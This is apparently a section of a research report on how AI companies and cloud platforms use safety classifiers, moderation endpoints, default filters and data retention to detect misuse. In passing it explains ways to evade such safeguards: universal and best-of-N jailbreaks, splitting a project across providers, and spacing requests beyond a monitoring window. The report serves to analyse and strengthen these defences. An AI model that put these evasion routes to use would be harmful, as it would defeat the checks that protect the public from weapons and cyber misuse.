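The Index's comparison of bug bounties shows more clearly which companies pay outsiders to attack their safeguards. Anthropic's private program covers its classifiers and offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions. xAI's program explicitly excluded model behavior, and the researchers found no public program at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. A bounty is good evidence that a company wants to find weaknesses, but Anthropic and OpenAI make participants sign nondisclosure agreements, so the public learns of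 the findings mainly from the companies.

The graders also counted Anthropic's constitutional classifiers among the industry's constructive efforts on "existential safety" but judged those efforts "entirely inadequate". That part of the Index concerns the control of future AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities, so the judgment is little evidence of how well the classifiers block weapons requests today.

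The benchmarks and news reports make the Index partly independent of the companies, but for safeguards it relies heavily on what companies publish or write in the survey. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling a company with weak safeguards from one that discloses little, so a low grade is not good evidence that a company has no classifier.

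### Comparisons of company policies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025, updated December 2025). The companies include Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere and Nvidia as well as the largest AI developers. All twelve policies include "deployment mitigations", meaning measures to prevent people from misusing a model's dangerous capabilities.

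The twelve companies may not all run classifiers, since a company could meet the description with refusal training or by restricting who can use the model. Many of the commitments also apply only once a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. Nine of the policies define such levels, and those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia do not. METR works from the policies' text, so its comparison is reliable on what companies have promised but does not test whether they have kept those promises. Four companies in the Index (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Mistral) had no policy for METR to compare.

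The Frontier Model Forum has better access because its members build these systems. Its report on mitigations explains why a developer might choose one kind of classifier over another. Prompting an existing language model to judge each exchange is easy to set up but expensive to run on heavy traffic. Training a dedicated classifier takes more work but costs less to run. Probes are the cheapest but may handle unfamiliar or complex cases poorly.

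However, the report is weak evidence of adoption. It covers methods that members are "employing or researching" without consistently separating the two, and it does not count how many members use each method. Two of its three examples of dedicated classifiers, Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard, are guard models for other people to download. They show that a tool is available, which is the weakest level of evidence, and do not establish what protects Gemini or Meta AI.

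### How much companies' safety claims depend on classifiers

The AI Lab Watch post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that classifiers became more important in 2025 because companies changed how they justified releasing their models. Until about May 2025, the leading companies argued that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities related to biological weapons. By August, all four companies the post compares had to argue that their models were safe despite having such capabilities.

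That argument holds only if classifiers and other safeguards stop people from misusing the model through the company's own services, and security stops them from stealing the weights. Even a perfect classifier would not stop a thief from running the model without it. The post describes theft as the harder problem and expresses doubt that the companies' security was good enough. It describes misuse through an API as a relatively small risk that companies largely know how to prevent.

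The companies' accounts suggest that "load-bearing" may be too strong a term in some cases. Anthropic described its ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution, and the Frontier Model Forum writes that developers typically combine several protections instead of relying on one. Neither account is a reply to the post, and several layers help only if the other layers work. Refusal training did little in Anthropic's first red-team test, but it stopped nearly all of OpenAI's biology jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra. Astra's safety case therefore probably depends less on classifiers than Sol's did.

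If a safety case depends on a classifier, it matters whether the company can later remove the classifier. The post quotes provisions from 2025 that would let OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic relax or reconsider their safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones. OpenAI's version required the company to acknowledge the change publicly, avoid a meaningful increase in risk and remain more protective than the competitor. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that such provisions were still common. SB 53 would probably allow a company to use one, because the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks and the provision would be part of the framework.

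## OpenAI's free moderation endpoint and how developers use it

Since at least 2021, OpenAI has offered a free classifier that companies building on its models can add to their products. It scores content for general harms such as hate and self-harm, and is separate from the misuse monitors that OpenAI runs on its own models. Customers choose whether to call it and what to do with the scores.

### The content filter of the GPT-3 API

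When OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for API access to its language model GPT-3, it was offering developers a free content filter and reviewing applications before they went live. The filter labeled each text 0 (safe), 1 (sensitive) or 2 (unsafe).

The filter was a language model. Code posted in *Content-Filter JS code*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, sends it the text followed by the word "Label:" and asks for a single token in reply. If the reply was 2, the developer's software checked the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that label. If it was below −0.355, a probability of about 70%, the software discarded the 2 as a likely false positive and used whichever of 0 and 1 was more probable, according to comments in the code that robgon-art (2021) posted as *Get warning level of text from GPT-3*.

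The cutoff confused people. In *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names*, a developer asked about a harmless text on Japanese words for animals, which had been labelled 2 (unsafe) with a log-probability of −0.3544. Someone replied that the text was "good to go" because this number was above the cutoff. This was backwards, because a log-probability closer to zero means more confidence, so the standard code would have kept the unsafe label.

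OpenAI required at least some customers to use the filter. In *Applying the content filter*, a founder without a technical background quotes the requirement as "Implement the Content Filter to prevent Unsafe (CF=2) completions." The founder had mistaken the filter's one-token setting for a limit on the product's own answers and wondered whether to apply for an exception. The documentation quoted in *Other languages and unsafe completions* only "generally" recommends not showing users text labeled 2. OpenAI reviewed applications before launch, so it had a chance to check whether they used the filter.

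### How OpenAI built the 2022 endpoint

The Moderation endpoint followed in August 2022 and returned a separate score for each kind of harm. In the launch announcement, *New and improved content moderation tooling*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) offered it free for content generated with OpenAI's API but said it did not support monitoring other traffic. Their paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), explains the method.

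The team started with a taxonomy because annotators given vague instructions label similar texts differently, and the model then learns from contradictory examples. The taxonomy had five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three severe subcategories (sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence). The rules also described what to allow, such as sex education or hate speech quoted in commentary on it.

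Finding enough harmful examples was harder. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so an annotator would have to read about 2,500 random prompts to find one. The researchers used active learning, in which they used the current model's scores to help choose what people would label next. In each round, they drew a large random sample from the traffic of customers who had consented, masked personal information, and scored every text. They then sent annotators a mix of random texts, high-scoring texts, and texts with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain.

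To test this, they trained a model on 6,000 public examples and improved it over three rounds, each time scoring 500,000 production texts and labeling about 2,000. Around 40% of the texts chosen by active learning were harmful, compared with 3.4% of randomly chosen ones. Self-harm made up 1.85% of the texts chosen by active learning and 0.09% of the random ones, or 37 versus about two in a batch of 2,000.

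The team also used GPT-3 to write examples. For self-harm, it gave the model a template that specified the narrator, the type of text and a random word to include, such as "camera". Early versions of the classifier had labeled the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. To reduce this bias, the team created another set of synthetic examples from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filling the blank with either a group of people or an object, such as a "black blanket". Only the sentences about people count as hateful, so the classifier has to learn that neither an insult nor the name of a group is enough on its own.

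Adding 69,000 of these curated examples raised the AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. Labeled production traffic then raised it much further, as the paper's results for three categories show.

| Training data | Hate | Self-harm | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 | 0.165 |
| Plus 69,000 curated synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 | 0.093 |
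| Plus 60,000 labeled production examples | 0.843 | 0.621 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples barely helped with self-harm and made the classifier worse at graphic violence. In another experiment, adding a much larger amount of uncurated synthetic text lowered overall performance. A small company without millions of real messages would therefore have struggled to build an equally good classifier, which is a strong argument for a shared service.

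Unlabeled traffic could fill part of the gap. The researchers trained a second component, a critic, to tell public examples from customer traffic, and penalized the classifier for representing the two in ways the critic could distinguish. In simplified form, the classifier minimized

loss = classification error + 0.01 × |average critic score on public text − average critic score on customer traffic|.

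With public examples alone, this raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the team had labeled production data, it added only about 0.01 and slightly lowered the hate score.

Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's classifier with Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments for toxicity. On OpenAI's own test set, OpenAI's classifier scored higher in every shared category, for example by 0.797 to 0.691 on hate. On Jigsaw's comments, Perspective scored higher on four of five labels. Both results are unsurprising, since each classifier did well on data labeled under its own rules. Two outside hate-speech datasets that OpenAI had not trained on give a fairer comparison. OpenAI's classifier scored higher on both, but by smaller margins (0.647 to 0.596 and 0.905 to 0.875).

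The paper reports several weaknesses in the classifier. Even after the team worked to reduce bias, the word "gay" could raise the hate score and the word "her" could raise the sexual score. Misspellings and spaced-out letters could also cause errors. Only about 5% of the training examples were in languages other than English, and the team had not rigorously tested the classifier on those languages.

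### Omni-moderation and its thirteen categories

OpenAI kept updating the text-only classifier, ending with text-moderation-007. In September 2024 it introduced a replacement, omni-moderation, built on GPT-4o, which reads both text and images. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports that the new classifier did better than the old one in 98% of the 40 languages tested. The largest gain was in Telugu, where the score was 6.4 times as high. In Spanish, French, Chinese and several other languages, the new classifier did better than the old one did in English. These results come from an internal test set that OpenAI describes as hard.

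Customers eventually had to move off the text-only models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company announced in April 2025 that it would retire them, and shut them down that October.

OpenAI published a specification for omni-moderation, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), in June 2026, almost two years after it released the model. The specification lists thirteen categories and gives the model's AUPRC on text for each.

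| Category | What it covers | Reads images | AUPRC on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Harassing language toward any target | No | 0.832 |
| Harassment/threatening | Harassment with violence or serious harm | No | 0.637 |
| Hate | Hate based on traits such as race, religion or disability | No | 0.790 |
| Hate/threatening | Hate with violence or serious harm | No | 0.711 |
| Illicit | Advice on wrongdoing, such as how to shoplift | No | 0.747 |
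| Illicit/violent | The same, with violence or obtaining a weapon | No | 0.725 |
| Self-harm | Depicting or encouraging self-harm | Yes | 0.841 |
| Self-harm/intent | Speakers describing their own self-harm or plans for it | Yes | 0.826 |
| Self-harm/instructions | Encouraging self-harm or explaining how to do it | Yes | 0.673 |
| Sexual | Content meant to arouse, or promoting sexual services | Yes | 0.950 |
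| Sexual/minors | Sexual content involving anyone under 18 | No | 0.872 |
| Violence | Death, violence or injury | Yes | 0.875 |
| Violence/graphic | The same in graphic detail | Yes | 0.822 |

No category is dedicated to biological weapons or cyberattacks. The two "illicit" categories could catch a plain request for help with either, but a question about growing a virus, phrased as laboratory work, might not fit any category. OpenAI's 2021 content rules banned spam, deception, political campaigning and malware, but these have no dedicated categories either.

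The classifier does not accept audio, so a voice product has to transcribe speech before checking it. If a developer sends an image without text, the classifier returns a score of 0 for the seven text-only categories, even though it has not checked the image for those harms. A developer could mistake these scores for a clean result, but can avoid this by reading a separate field in the response that lists which inputs each score applies to.

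### What the accuracy figures mean

AUPRC averages precision over all thresholds, so a score of 0.950 does not mean that 95% of classifications are right. The score for threatening harassment is 0.637, so a developer who wants to catch most cases of it will have to accept many false alarms.

The ranking of the categories is less certain because OpenAI does not report what share of the test set is harmful in each category. Threatening harassment may score lower than sexual content partly because the test set has fewer examples of it. The information sheet has no accuracy figures for images, and its tests date from September 2024.

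The sheet and the 2022 paper refer to the same public test set, so their scores can be roughly compared. The score for harassment rose from 0.619 to 0.832 and for graphic violence from 0.606 to 0.822. Hate hardly changed (0.797 to 0.790), and sexual content fell from 0.970 to 0.950. OpenAI must have added or changed some labels, because five of today's categories did not exist in 2022, so small differences mean little. Still, the move to a much more capable underlying model does not seem to have improved hate detection in English. Its clearest gains were in other languages and in categories where the old classifier was weak.

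On live traffic, precision would be much lower. If 0.04% of prompts involve self-harm, as in 2022, only one in 29 self-harm flags from a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would be correct.

### From a score to a decision

A developer sends the endpoint a text and receives an overall verdict called "flagged" and, for each category, a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1. The endpoint never blocks anything itself, so the developer's own software has to act on the results.

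Suppose a user types the line '"I will kill you," whispered the captain.' The endpoint might flag the message overall and return these invented scores: 0.71 for violence, 0.28 for threatening harassment and almost nothing for the other categories. A fiction-writing tool might block violence only above 0.95, and so let this line through and perhaps log the score. A homework app for children might hold anything above 0.5, show the pupil a short notice and send the message to a member of staff. If the writing tool relied on the overall verdict instead, it would interrupt its users every time a character made a threat.

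The right response also depends on the category. A high score for self-harm intent is a reason to show a helpline, and deleting the message without offering help could do harm. For child safety, OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* suggests blocking content, sending it to a human reviewer, intervening on the account or adding friction for repeat offenders.

Since 2024, OpenAI has calibrated the endpoint's scores to represent probabilities. In a large set of texts that score 0.71 for violence, about 71% can be expected to break OpenAI's policy on violence. This holds only for traffic that resembles the data OpenAI used for calibration, and OpenAI's policy may be stricter than the developer's.

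#### Why thresholds go out of date

OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint and warns that developers may need to recalibrate rules based on its scores. A new model is trained on different examples, so it gives the same text a somewhat different score. If the score for the captain's line drops from 0.71 to 0.48, the homework app stops catching it, even though the app's code hasn't changed.

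A developer can guard against this by keeping a human-labeled sample of its own messages. After an upgrade, it scores the sample again and picks the threshold that restores the old balance between missed cases and false alarms. It can also request a dated version of the model instead of the latest one, but this only postpones the work, because OpenAI can shut that version down, as it did with text-moderation-007.

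OpenAI expected calibration to make scores more consistent from one model to the next. There has been little chance to test this, because the June 2026 information sheet still describes the September 2024 version.

### Scores returned with the answer

Until June 2026, developers who wanted to check both a prompt and an answer had to call the moderation endpoint separately from the main model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company began returning moderation scores with the answer on June 4, through both the Responses API and the Chat Completions API. Developers receive the scores only if they add a setting to the request.

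Getting moderation scores in the same call as the model's answer saves a separate call but does not block anything. The model answers as usual even when the prompt scores high, so the developer has to check the scores before showing the answer. The scores cover the prompt, the answer, and the data passed between the model and its tools, but not the tool descriptions. A refusal of a harmful request can be flagged because it mentions the harm. The moderation step can also return an error instead of scores, and the developer then has to decide whether to show an unchecked answer.

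The moderation model gives a single set of scores to a finished text. This is awkward for products that stream, meaning that they display an answer word by word as the model writes it, because the scores arrive only once the answer is complete. An answer that starts out harmless may become harmful later. Anthropic's output classifiers, by contrast, can score an unfinished answer.

A developer who streams answers can therefore hold each one back until the scores arrive, which makes the product feel slow, or show it immediately and erase it if the scores are bad, as DeepSeek's app did with political subjects. The developer could also send the answer to the standalone endpoint in pieces, which requires more calls and gives each one less context.

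Some developers doubted that the feature was useful. In *New feature*, a forum thread about the launch, one pointed out that the scores don't stop a harmful prompt from reaching OpenAI's model, so the customer's account is still at risk of a ban. The developer added that OpenAI can also penalize customers for biology, cyber and other misuse that the endpoint does not classify. A reply, apparently from OpenAI's staff, recommended screening user input with the standalone endpoint first. Another developer liked the feature for chains of model calls, where one answer becomes the next prompt, because the combined check saves a step each time.

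### A separate classifier for child sexual abuse images

Omni-moderation checks text, but not images, for sexual content involving minors, and OpenAI tells developers never to send it suspected child sexual abuse images. OpenAI recommends hash matching for known images, which reduces each image to a digital fingerprint and compares it with a list of fingerprints from confirmed abuse material. Hash matching can recognize an image even after someone has resized it, but it cannot recognize a new image because the list has no matching fingerprint.

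In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that can help with new images by returning one signal for possible abuse material and another for possible AI-generated abuse material. OpenAI's *Release notes* describe it as free for approved organizations and intended to help them decide which images human reviewers should look at first. Developers have to call it separately because OpenAI does not return its results with a generated answer. Because it requires approval, a small company cannot add it in an afternoon, as it could the general endpoint.

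### Who uses the endpoint

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many developers call the endpoint, how many texts it scores, or what share of API traffic passes through it. The service is free, so spending figures would not show its use either.

OpenAI's current advice is weaker than the old filter requirement. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests the endpoint as a way to reduce unsafe answers but adds that developers may prefer to build their own filter, so a customer can follow the advice without ever calling the endpoint. The Playground, a web page where developers try out models, is an exception because it automatically checks the text it generates. OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* acknowledges that this check will wrongly flag some safe text and asks users to report these errors. The check does not protect people who use the finished product.

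OpenAI has loosened its rules on who may use the endpoint. The documentation once allowed developers to use it only to check the inputs and outputs of OpenAI's APIs. Users in the forum thread *Can I use Open AI Moderation API agaist non-Open AI content?* noticed that OpenAI had replaced this restriction with a statement that the endpoint was free "for most developers", and wondered whether they could now use it with other companies' models. By September 2024, OpenAI was offering it to all developers and naming ElevenLabs, which makes its own audio models, as a customer. Potential users therefore include companies that do not build on OpenAI's models.

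ElevenLabs uses the endpoint alongside its own tools to scan content generated by its products. OpenAI has also named Grammarly, which uses the endpoint in its writing assistant, and Inworld, which used it in 2022 to keep AI characters suitable for their audiences. These examples show that real products have relied on the endpoint, but suppliers pick examples to advertise their services, and three companies are weak evidence of what other developers do. OpenAI already had tens of thousands of developers using its API in 2021.

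The *New feature* thread includes developers who moderate content without the endpoint. One describes a system, in production for months, that asks an ordinary vision model to judge uploaded images. Another has run a comment moderation plugin for several years and several million checks. That plugin apparently also uses an ordinary language model, which replies with a single digit, so its checks should not count as use of the endpoint. Both products have an input classifier of a kind, but a count of endpoint customers would miss them.

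Developers have complained of "too many requests" errors, in one case on the first call. These complaints are further evidence that developers use the endpoint, but they don't show how common its use is. Calls do not count toward a customer's monthly usage limit, according to OpenAI's *Is the Moderation endpoint free to use?*, but a separate cap on how quickly a customer can send them depends on the customer's usage tier. Customers move up a tier by buying more credit. A company that uses the endpoint only to check another developer's model may therefore be stuck with a low cap, and must delay messages or let them through unchecked when it reaches that cap.

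Other complaints concern both false flags and missed content. One developer reported that the word "elimination" in a mathematics question triggered flags for self-harm and violence, and another that the classifier often missed harmful text. These reports come from people who ran into problems, so they cannot establish an error rate.

Some calls to the endpoint may not come from live products. Markov and colleagues suggested that researchers could use moderation classifiers to filter training data and evaluate language models, and released their labeled test set. Filtering one large dataset could take millions of calls without screening any user messages, so it would be hard to estimate the number of protected products even from a published total of calls.

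## Which filters API platforms apply by default and which they leave to customers

API platforms run some filters that customers cannot turn off and others that stay on unless a customer changes a setting. Other filters, such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint, run only when a developer calls them. Platforms differ in which filters they treat each way, so an application can gain or lose a filter when its developer moves it to another cloud, even if the model stays the same.

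### Filters that customers cannot turn off

The default filters mostly cover severe misuse and child sexual abuse material. OpenAI and Anthropic apply their own misuse classifiers on their APIs and relax them only for customers in trusted access programs. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* lists Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the small Haiku 5.5 alongside Fable models as having classifiers that can decline a request. Anthropic does not specify which subjects the Haiku 5.5 classifiers cover.

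Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a developer guide that covers Gemini 4 Argon, describes protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons that apply to every prompt and response. The word "protections" could cover the model's refusal training as well as classifiers. Google also lists fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and for answers that could expose sensitive personal data, such as account numbers.

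Amazon Bedrock, the AI platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS), has a weaker form of permanent screening. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said in April 2026 that classifiers label harmful content in inputs and outputs, and AWS uses the results to look for recurring abuse. After a flag, AWS could question the customer or suspend its access, but only apparent child abuse images led to an immediate block. AWS wrote that it "may" run these classifiers, so it did not commit to checking all traffic.

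### Azure's filters, which start switched on

Microsoft's Azure cloud is the clearest case of a general content filter that is on by default. For the OpenAI models it hosts, Microsoft checks prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It rates the severity of each text as safe, low, medium or high, and blocks anything rated medium or above. A violent scene in a novel usually counts as low and gets through, while instructions for attacking a person count as medium. Microsoft also checks prompts for jailbreaks, and answers for copyrighted text and code.

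Any Microsoft customer can raise the threshold so that the filter blocks only the most severe content. Turning a filter off requires approval, and Microsoft considers requests only from managed customers, meaning those with a Microsoft account team, and from members of eligible programs. In December 2025, Microsoft said it was not accepting new managed customers at that time.

Microsoft calls a set of filters a guardrail. If a customer assigns a guardrail to an agent, it completely replaces the one on the underlying model. In an example from Microsoft, the agent's guardrail checks the user's request and the final answer for violence but not the data passing between the agent and its tools. Violent content in that data could get through even if the model's own guardrail were strict.

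The same documentation mistakenly labels the "Low" threshold as the least restrictive and "High" as the most restrictive, although "Low" flags everything from low severity upward and "High" flags only the most severe content. A developer who trusted the labels and chose "High" for a children's app would get the weakest filter that customers can select without approval.

### Filters that customers have to add

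Google offers adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreak attempts on the Gemini API. They are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later because of "the model's inherent safety", according to Google's *Safety settings*. In November 2025, Google still documented a default that blocked content with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe. A developer who never set a threshold could therefore have lost the filters by upgrading to a newer model. Google now relies more on refusal training for this kind of content, whereas developers have added classifiers for weapons and cyberattacks.

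The settings on Google's two developer platforms also work differently. The Gemini API filters text only by how likely it is to be unsafe, not by how severe the harm is. Google's example is that "The robot punched me" may have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though the second is arguably more severe. Google Cloud's API uses both probability and severity by default, but filters set through its web console use only probability. On Google Cloud, a filter that is off returns no scores. Some customers can instead have the filter return scores without blocking anything, which would suit a company with its own moderation system.

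On Bedrock, customers build their own filters with a product called Guardrails. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the sequence. The customer chooses policies, such as content filters or a list of banned topics, and names the guardrail in each request to the model. Bedrock checks the input against all the policies in parallel. If the input violates any of them, Bedrock returns a message the customer wrote in advance. Otherwise, it checks the model's answer and can replace it or mask sensitive details.

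AWS charges for each policy the customer uses, which gives customers a financial reason to leave out policies they consider unnecessary. The customer pays only for the input check if the guardrail blocks a prompt, but pays for the input check, the output check and the generated answer if it blocks an answer.

Developers can also use Guardrails as a separate moderation service, without calling a model on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. They can check only the user's words and skip search results or earlier conversation. Harmful text in a retrieved web page would then reach the model unchecked, whereas Fable's classifiers review everything the model reads. Mistral's moderation service is optional too and, like OpenAI's endpoint, returns scores that the developer's software has to act on.

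AWS updates the models behind Guardrails automatically and advises customers to keep testing their settings. Google Cloud instead ties its adjustable filters to the version of the main model and does not update them after release. This keeps the filters' behavior stable, but the filter on an older model may miss newer kinds of attack.

### Open-weight models on a cloud platform

A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can add the classifier that the download lacks. Microsoft filters the same four categories by default for models in its catalog that customers use through a "serverless" API, meaning that Microsoft runs the machines. The default threshold is medium for text models and low, which is stricter, for image models. Filtering is unavailable for certain model types.

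Bedrock leaves content filtering to the customer for both open-weight and other models. By November 2026, AWS was keeping classifier-flagged traffic from OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but it exempted OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. The difference probably reflects the closed models' greater capabilities, and anyone barred from using gpt-oss on Bedrock could download it anyway.

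### The defaults compared

The table sorts the main safety filters by how much control customers have over them. Dates are those of the documentation copy or, where there is no dated documentation, the latest announcement.

| Platform | Always on | On unless the customer changes it | Off until the customer adds it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Child safety and other core harms | None | Harassment, hate, sexual content, dangerous content, jailbreaks | Oct. 27, 2026 |
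| Gemini on Google Cloud | Child sexual abuse material, sensitive personal data | None | Harassment, hate, sexual content, dangerous content | Jul. 25, 2026 |
| OpenAI models on Azure | None listed | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, jailbreaks, copyrighted material | Extra controls, such as one for personal data | Jun. 5–11, 2026 |
| Other catalog models on Microsoft's serverless API | None listed | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | Custom filters | Jun. 12, 2026 |
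| Amazon Bedrock | Abuse detection, with blocking for apparent child abuse images | None | Guardrails | Sep. 3 and Nov. 4, 2026 |
| Anthropic API | Misuse classifiers on recent models | None | Fallback after a block | Nov. 24, 2026 |
| OpenAI API | Misuse monitors on recent models | None | Moderation endpoint, scores returned with the answer | Jun.–Aug. 2026 |
| Mistral API | — | — | Moderation endpoint | Nov. 2024 |

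Documentation is good evidence of a default because developers write software that relies on it, but it can be inconsistent or out of date. One Google Cloud page lists "off" as the default for recent models but further down still marks a medium threshold as the default. Anthropic's list of models with classifiers still omitted Fable 5.2 two weeks after its release, though Anthropic's help page confirms that the model has them.

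None of this documentation gives the share of customers who change a setting, and that share largely determines how many applications have a filter. If 5% of customers on every platform changed the default settings, a general content filter would run for at least 95% of Azure customers but no more than 5% of Gemini API customers.

### What a developer sees when Fable 5's classifier fires

On the Gemini API, a blocked request produces an error. On Anthropic's API, it returns HTTP status 200, the standard code for success, with the "stop_reason" field set to "refusal". If the block came before the model wrote anything, the answer is empty, so an application that checks only for errors could show its user a blank reply.

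This mechanism is older than Fable. Since the Claude 4 models, the API has returned the same stop reason when a classifier interrupts a streaming answer, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial answer.

The response usually includes a short explanation and one of five categories, though some refusals have no category. The category determines whether the customer pays for a request that the classifier blocks before the model produces any output.

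| Category | What it covers | Customer pays? |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Help with malware, exploits and similar harms | No |
| bio | Dangerous laboratory methods and other biological harm | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Development of competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Other areas of Anthropic's usage policy | No |

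Anthropic charges for some refusals so that large-scale attacks on its safeguards cost more. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, an attacker who sent 100,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each would pay $1,000 even if the classifier blocked them all. A legitimate customer would pay $1 if the classifier blocked a request that included a 100,000-token document.

The billing rule is also some indirect evidence of accuracy. Anthropic charges for refusals in the three categories where it measured few false positives as of September 2026, which suggests that false positives were more common in the other two. Anthropic presumably counts false positives by its own rules, which deliberately cover a lot of legitimate biology. It advises against using Fable for professional biology research, so a virologist could pay for a refusal that Anthropic counts as correct.

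#### Fallback on the API and in the app

The API sends a blocked request to another model only if the developer has set this up. The simplest way is to add one setting to the request, and Anthropic then picks a fallback model according to the category. Developers can instead name up to three models to try in order, or write the retry themselves. According to Anthropic's documentation, the one-setting method is still in beta and available only on Anthropic's own API and one of the ways of using Claude through Google Cloud. Haiku 5.5 does not support it.

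Even with fallback on, the user may not get an answer. The second model can refuse too, and if it is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal. For about an hour after a successful fallback, the API sends later requests in the conversation straight to the second model. This avoids another predictable refusal, but one flagged message can leave the user with a less capable model for the next several questions.

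When a classifier blocks a request in the Claude apps, the conversation switches to an Opus model by default, and the app labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. Switching back can trigger another block, because the original request is still part of the conversation. On the API, the developer decides whether to tell the user that a classifier blocked the request.

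### Why misuse detection conflicts with zero data retention

Most real-time filters judge one exchange or one conversation, but some attacks become visible only across many. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of slightly altered versions of the same prompt until one gets through. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of success and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

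1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

A reviewer who could see all 500 together would easily spot the attack. A count of blocked requests might also catch it, without anyone storing the text. But the count would not help with a project that an attacker had split into harmless-looking steps, because none of the steps would trigger a block. To find such a project, a company has to compare the content of the requests, which requires storing it.

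Many businesses do not want their AI provider to store their data. Banks, hospitals and law firms handle information that few people may legally see, and some have chosen zero data retention for that reason. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, and these can include prompts, answers and classifier results. Customers need approval to keep their content out of the logs. On Azure, Microsoft can store prompts and answers for human review. If Microsoft approves a customer's request to turn off this storage, automated checks may still run on incoming API requests. The customer can confirm in their account settings that storage is off.

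#### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring that all prompts and answers on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability be kept for 30 days, including on other companies' clouds. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Businesses with zero data retention had to allow storage or stay on older Claude models.

Anthropic promised not to train models on the data. By default, its employees cannot read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can when an automated system flags content. Anthropic logs each access. It deletes the data after 30 days, with exceptions for flagged content and legal requirements.

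The rule also changed what cloud companies do. In April 2026, AWS described its abuse detection on Bedrock as fully automated, with no storage of inputs or outputs and no human review. By November, it was storing all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff could review what the classifiers flagged. AWS does not share this data with Anthropic, so if an attacker split a project between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, each company would have records of only part of it.

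#### OpenAI's zero-retention offer

On August 19, OpenAI took the opposite position, promising in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that eligible API customers could use its most advanced models without OpenAI keeping their prompts or answers. It acknowledged that its existing safety systems for these customers evaluated each interaction separately, although some serious risks may appear only across several interactions.

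To close that gap, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing it with early customers and would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal. The data still has to be stored, so OpenAI requires customers who combine zero retention with this system to set up storage they control. OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention, so the August offer is not a permanent guarantee.

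#### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a similar compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business can keep the logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer, whose own staff investigate them, and Anthropic's employees do not need to read anything. Customers choose which controls to enable. The service is free, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

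Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves, and that Anthropic has not explained why it needs 30 days of data or how long the rolling window is. An attacker who spaced requests further apart than the window might escape notice.

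Sending alerts to the customer makes sense when an outsider has stolen the customer's access key, since the customer wants to stop the thief. It works less well when the people running the account are misusing the model, because they may receive the alert themselves. Anthropic's real-time classifiers would still block individual requests in either case.

The system was not yet broadly available when Anthropic announced it. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still described a phased rollout and offered eligible businesses temporary zero retention for their internal applications on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. AWS documents this exemption for Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock through December 31, 2026. Until the new system reaches these businesses, Anthropic can block their individual requests but has no stored conversations to search for the patterns that led it to introduce the June rule.

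## Safety classifiers published alongside open-weight models

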